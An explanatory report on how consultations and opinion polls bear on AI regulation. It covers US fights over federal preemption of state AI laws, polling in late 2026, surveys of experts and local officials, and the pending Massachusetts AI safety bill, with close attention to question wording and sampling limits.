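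Some replies don't come from real supporters. In 2017 the American communications regulator received more than 22 million comments on its internet rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Language models make fake replies harder to detect, because one person can produce thousands of letters that make the same argument in different words. Analysts can look for other signs, such as many replies arriving within minutes of each other, but officials are safer judging replies by their arguments than by how many there are.

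In Canada, some of the people most worried about human rights boycotted the consultation, so the official replies probably understate that concern. A letter-writing campaign has the opposite effect, but it is easier to correct for because analysts can remove duplicate letters, while they have no way to recover the replies missing from a boycott.

### What consultations do better than surveys

A consultation is often better than a poll at showing officials where a draft rule might go wrong, because respondents can study the proposal for weeks, consult a lawyer and describe problems a pollster might not have thought to ask about. In the Commission's consultation, for example, businesses objected to treating all AI used in recruitment as high-risk. The Commission knew of this objection when it kept recruitment on its high-risk list. Some businesses also thought the definition of AI was too broad,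 while some civil society groups thought it was too narrow to cover automated decisions.

The number of respondents who raise a point matters much less for this purpose. If one company shows that a definition would accidentally cover ordinary spreadsheets, the drafters should fix it even if no one else noticed.

Consultations can also reach groups that a national survey would barely include. In Canada, 272 respondents came from the arts, entertainment and recreation, whereas a random sample of 1,000 adults would probably include a few dozen at most. They raised specific issues, such as consent before AI companies use creative work. Their replies can't show how many artists, or Canadians overall, want this.

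A government that needs both kinds of evidence could run the consultation first, then use the objections to write questions for a random-sample survey or to prepare the briefing for a deliberative poll. Canada, for example, could have combined the proposal in artists' replies with the cost raised in companies' replies, and asked a representative sample whether companies should need artists' permission to train AI on their work, even if this made Canadian AI more expensive to develop.

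## American polls and the attempt to block state AI laws

Since 2025, much of the argument in the United States has been about who may write AI rules, whereas the European and Canadian consultations were about what the rules should contain. On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives narrowly passed President Trump's budget bill, which included a clause barring states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Congress offered no national rules in their place. Blocking state laws through a national law or order on the same subject is called preemption. About six weeks later the Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1.

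Campaigners had meanwhile published polls showing that most voters opposed the clause. The polls and the vote are weaker evidence than they seem that senators followed public opinion.

### The polls against the ten-year ban

Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns for children's safety online, surveyed 1,022 voters with the polling company Echelon Insights. It released the results a week after the House vote in *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban on State AI* (2025). Three of the results show how much the answers depended on the wording.

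| What the question or statement put to voters | Result |
|---|---|
| Including a ten-year bar on state AI regulation in the budget bill | 59% opposed |
| Congress should not stop states from regulating AI and technology, because this could roll back protections for children | 70% agreed |
| AI is exciting but risky, and states shouldn't have to "sit on the sidelines for a full decade" | 81% agreed |

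The 81% comes from a statement that few people would reject, and the 70% from one that gives a reason for agreeing. The 59% is the best of the three because its question was closest to what the Senate had to decide. But some Democrats may have been opposing Trump's budget bill more than the AI clause, so the answers of Republicans, who had less reason to dislike the bill, are more informative. Republicans opposed the clause by 50% to 31%. If about 400 respondents were Republicans, that 19-point lead has a margin of error of about 9 points, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

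An academic poll from April 2025, before the House vote, asked more broadly whether the government should strictly regulate AI. Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues report in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* that 58% of Americans agreed, including 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. They describe this as agreement between the parties because party made no significant difference once they had adjusted for other characteristics. But one of those characteristics was ideology, which overlaps so much with party that adjusting for it removes much of the difference between Democrats and Republicans. The question also didn't specify which government should regulate AI, so someone who wanted strict national rules and no state ones would have agreed.

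### Why 99 senators voted to remove it

Public opinion can't be the whole explanation, because the House passed the clause when most people already wanted AI regulated. Senators also faced pressure from officials in their own states. According to Eichen and colleagues, state attorneys general, state legislators and 17 Republican governors publicly opposed the clause. These officials stood to lose some of their own powers, and a state that regulated AI would have given up access to $500 million in federal funds for broadband and AI infrastructure.

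Child-safety concerns also affected the final negotiations. Common Sense Media had led a coalition of 77 organisations that asked congressional leaders to reject the ban. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, and Ted Cruz, the clause's main supporter in the Senate, agreed on a compromise that would have shortened the ban to five years and exempted some child-safety laws. Blackburn then abandoned it, saying that the text could still let big technology companies exploit children, creative workers and others, and joined the effort to remove the clause.

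The 99 votes for removal overstate how many senators objected to preemption. Cruz himself voted for removal once his side had clearly lost. The near-unanimous vote also makes it impossible to measure the effect of public opinion by comparing senators. If the vote had been 55 to 45, a researcher could have checked whether senators from states with more opposition to the clause were more likely than others in their party to vote against it.

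The pressures were also connected, since most governors and attorneys general have to win elections themselves, and campaigners used polls to make their case. Perhaps senators concluded from the polls that defending state laws was safe, while governors and child-safety groups made it urgent. That is a guess about motives. Eichen and colleagues write only that lawmakers were in line with public opinion, "whatever motivated" them.

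### Preemption after the vote

The federal government tried again to block state AI laws five months later. The table draws mainly on Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

| Date | Step | What it meant for state AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Executive order by President Trump | A federal task force challenges them in court, and states with "onerous" laws lose some broadband money |
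| March 2026 | White House proposals to Congress | A "minimally burdensome national standard" would replace them |
| June 2026 | Draft bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Preemption for three years |
| July 2026 | Proposed policy statement by the Federal Trade Commission | Laws like Colorado's 2024 act would give way where they conflict with federal regulation |
| November 2026 | Trahan's outline for a later bill, the FRONTIER Act | State laws that protect people more than the federal one would stand |

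By the end of November 2026, Congress had passed none of this into law. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel state laws without Congress.

The June draft drew criticism from people who wanted stricter rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the draft would also have made existing federal AI programmes permanent by writing them into law.

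Campaigners also polled Trahan's constituents in Massachusetts. Tech Oversight Project's *TOP-PPP POLL* (2026) reported on 1 June that a wide majority opposed her "efforts to weaken" protections against catastrophic risks from AI. If the questions used similar language, the result was almost guaranteed, because hardly anyone favours weakening a protection. Trahan has since moved towards the campaigners' position. Her November outline calls for "floor preemption", under which the federal law sets a minimum and states may go further. Her constituents may have influenced her, but so may her party's win in that month's elections, which gives Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January.

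The 2025 polls are a poor guide to how voters would see a federal minimum, because they were about a ten-year ban on state laws with no federal law to replace them. The most relevant result from Common Sense Media's poll is that 73% wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI, which is compatible with a federal minimum but not with a ban on state laws. A better question for 2027 would describe a specific federal law and ask whether states should be free to set stricter rules, mentioning both the extra protection and the cost to companies of following different rules in different states.

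### What Americans said in late 2026

By autumn 2026 every major poll found majority support for more control of AI, though the polls asked about different things. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the progressive polling project Navigator Research, reports that 66% wanted more regulation of AI, up six points since December 2025, and 12% wanted less. Majorities of Democrats (74%), Republicans (61%) and independents (56%) wanted more regulation.

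In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 86% of respondents supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. That support is 20 points higher than Navigator found for regulation in general, although Navigator's question mentioned no drawback. One reason may be the word "independent". When Navigator asked people to pick the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, 48% chose independent experts and 33% chose a new federal agency.

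Many respondents also wanted the slower development that the question presented as a drawback. Elsewhere in the Quinnipiac poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. For those people, slower development was a reason to support the standards. A question with a drawback most people would dislike, such as higher prices or a later date for new medical tools, would be a harder test of support.

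Between 24 and 28 September, the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC asked 2,140 adults from a randomly recruited panel about the pace of AI development. This was the most carefully sampled of the autumn polls. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly and about a quarter at the right pace. The published margin of 2.9 points implies an effective sample of about 1,140. Majorities in both parties said "too quickly", but Democrats (76%) were much more likely to say so than Republicans (54%).

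Regular users of AI were less anxious about it, but wanted regulation almost as much as everyone else. In Navigator's survey, 26% of frequent users were more anxious than hopeful, compared with 58% of people who used AI rarely or never. Yet 62% of frequent users wanted more regulation, only four points below the figure for all respondents. A University of Southern California survey of 2,980 people in October found the same pattern. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) reports that 73% of daily users and 76% of non-users said the government was doing too little to regulate AI. In Britain, the Tony Blair Institute had hoped that familiarity would reduce worry about AI. The American figures suggest that familiarity may not reduce demand for regulation, even if it does reduce worry.

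The overall figure in the Californian survey was 76%, compared with 68% in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey. The two surveys used different panels, so the difference doesn't show that opinion shifted between them. The university's survey also asked about data centres, which many people dislike for other reasons.

These questions don't settle what a law should contain. A Johns Hopkins poll came closer, finding that more than 70% of respondents wanted a right to deal with a human. A legislature could enact such a right but would have to decide which companies and decisions it covers. The polls also don't settle whether the federal government or the states should take the lead.

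### How much voters care

Legislators also need to know whether the issue will affect how people vote. Navigator asked people to choose five issues for the president and Congress to focus on. In December 2025, 7% chose AI. The figure rose to 11% in August, 16% in September and 21% in October, the largest increase for any issue that year. AI was then level with crime and taxes, but far behind inflation (61%), jobs and the economy (44%) and health care (41%).

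At most about a third of the people who wanted more regulation also chose AI (21 out of 66, if everyone who chose AI wanted more regulation). The rest considered at least five other issues more urgent.

In a hypothetical district of 100,000 voters, 66,000 want an AI law and 12,000 oppose it. If one in 50 supporters would change their vote over the issue, the district's legislator would gain 1,320 votes by backing the law. If one in five opponents would, perhaps because they work for technology companies, the legislator would lose 2,400. Backing the law would therefore lose the legislator votes overall, even though supporters outnumber opponents by more than five to one. Donations and lobbying can have a similar effect.

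Neither party has enough of an advantage on AI to make it a campaign issue. In the Associated Press and NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Smith (2026) writes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that AI was rarely the main issue in the November 2026 campaigns. The Democrats' win therefore does not show what voters think of state AI laws, though it will probably affect those laws.

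### Experts and local officials

Politicians sometimes dismiss public worries about AI as ignorance. Asking experts the same questions is one way to test this. For a report published in April 2025, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, whom it found mainly through lists of authors and speakers at AI conferences.

Pew found that 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. But similar shares of the two groups, 56% of experts and 58% of the public, worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far. Worry about weak regulation therefore extends to people who know AI well and to some who expect it to do good. However, the experts were conference speakers, who may not represent everyone who works in AI, and academics could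 easily differ from company engineers.

Pew also interviewed some of the experts at length. Interviews are especially useful here because the figures alone don't show why someone optimistic about AI would still worry about weak rules. One expert might fear rare disasters, while another might think the benefits depend on good rules.

Local officials held similar views even before AI became a prominent political issue. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, towns and cities in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT. Across both years, 64% agreed that the government should regulate AI and 16% disagreed. Officials were also asked about specific policies. Stricter data privacy rules had 80% support and checks on hiring software for bias had 52%,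 while 58% opposed a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. To keep the questionnaire short, the researchers showed each official five of 15 policies, so each policy question had about 340 responses. The margin of error on the 52% is about 5 points, too wide to say that a majority supported those checks.

Support for regulation rose between the two surveys. Hatz and colleagues emphasise the rise among Republicans, a majority of whom supported regulation by 2023. But in their statistical model, the change among Republicans did not differ significantly from the change among Democrats. The surveys also sampled different officials each year, so they can't show who changed their minds.

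The officials' doubts about their own readiness may matter more for policy. About 54% did not feel informed enough to make decisions about AI, and 57% thought their local government was unlikely to have to make any in the next few years. Politicians who feel uninformed may rely heavily on whoever offers them information, such as a campaign group, a company or a university.

### What gets a legislator's attention

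Political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff tested what kind of information is effective with legislators. *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023) describes their field experiment with all 7,355 state legislators in the United States. Working with The Future Society, an AI policy think tank, they emailed the legislators about AI policy and varied the message at random. Some emails told a story about AI's effects, some offered expert information and others gave only a general message. They also varied whether the email presented AI mainly as an ethical issue or as a matter of economic and technological competition.

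They measured engagement by whether legislators clicked on links to more material or responded to a webinar invitation. Stories and expert information produced about the same engagement, and both produced more than the general message. This suggests that quotations from interviews may catch a legislator's attention as effectively as a table of results. Combining the two might work better, but the experiment didn't test that.

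A click is weak evidence of how a legislator would vote. An assistant may have opened the email, or an opponent of regulation may have wanted to see the other side's arguments. Voting for a bill can also lose a legislator donors and allies and take time from other bills, whereas reading a fact sheet has no such consequences. The experiment took place before ChatGPT, when AI was a new subject for most legislatures. Legislators who now receive many messages about AI may respond differently.

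The messages also contained no information about what voters wanted, so the experiment can't show whether polls influence legislators. Daniel Butler and David Nickerson tested this in another field experiment, in which they gave a random half of New Mexico's state legislators poll results from their own districts about a spending proposal. They reported in 2011 that those legislators were more likely than the others to vote in line with their constituents. Researchers could repeat this with a state AI bill. The effect might be smaller, because AI companies lobby hard and most voters have other priorities.

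### The Massachusetts bill

In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate debated AI safety rules as part of a large economic development bill. Three days before the scheduled debate, the MassINC Polling Group, a Boston company, released the Anthropic-sponsored poll that found 75% support.

MassINC Polling Group's *Anthropic AI Survey* (2026) includes the full questionnaire. The company contacted 1,264 registered voters from the state's voter list between 23 June and 1 July. The main question described a proposal to require the largest AI companies to assess catastrophic risks, publish safety plans and report serious incidents, with penalties for failing to comply. It then listed dangers such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks, but gave no argument against the proposal. Among respondents, 51% strongly supported the proposal, 24% somewhat supported it and 13% opposed it.

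Only 13% of respondents had heard a great deal or a fair amount about the state's efforts to make such rules, and 34% had heard nothing, so their answers probably depended heavily on the survey's description of the proposal. They had also just answered a question about whether unregulated AI could cause those same dangers, which may have raised support. In one of the California polls, an earlier question about jobs may have had the opposite effect.

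Support was weaker for another part of the bill, a fund to support AI companies and research, with 50% in favour and 31% against. Respondents also wanted the state to act without waiting for the federal government, by 66% to 21%. Nearly half of the 21%, or about 10% of all respondents, thought the state should pass no rules even if the federal government did nothing, which suggests little public support for a ban on state laws.

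The poll included open-ended questions. The 65% who were more concerned than excited about AI described their greatest concern in their own words, and the company sorted the answers into categories. Job loss and the economy came first, at 32%. Loss of skills and misinformation followed at 16% each, and 15% mentioned misuse of AI or AI taking over, the category closest to the bill's subject. Many voters therefore supported a bill about catastrophes while worrying most about something else. They may have been sincere about both, but passing the bill would not have addressed the most common worry.

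The question also left out the provision that later caused the most argument. MassINC Polling Group's announcement, *Massachusetts voters support state oversight of powerful AI models to mitigate risks*, says that 75% would support "the package" that lawmakers were considering. But *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the Senate's version also required outside organisations to review the most advanced models for catastrophic risks at least every 120 days. The results would be public, but the state couldn't use them to stop a company's work. Anthropic praised the bill, while OpenAI warned that the reviews would delay models that could help defend against cyberattacks. The poll can't show which company voters would agree with. Respondents strongly supported regular checks for very serious harm (85%), but that question didn't specify who would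 carry them out.

OpenAI preferred the approach in Illinois, where a new law requires a yearly audit of whether companies follow their own safety plans. Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* describes overwhelming support for the bill from both parties and support from AI companies. The law is consistent with what the public wanted, but it may have passed easily because the companies could accept it. Massachusetts is a better test of public influence because a major company objected there.

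The Massachusetts Senate passed its bill, a $575 million borrowing package that included the AI rules, just after midnight on 24 July, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026). The state House had passed its own version 148 to 2, without any AI rules. Six legislators, three from each chamber, have been negotiating a joint version since 30 July. They had still not agreed by early December, according to Mendelsohn's *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (2026).

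Like the federal ban in 2025, the AI provisions are a small part of a much larger bill, so whether they pass may depend on disputes unrelated to AI. The governor, Maura Healey, did not include them in her original proposal and would also have to accept them. The bill will lapse if the two chambers don't pass a joint version by 5 January 2027.
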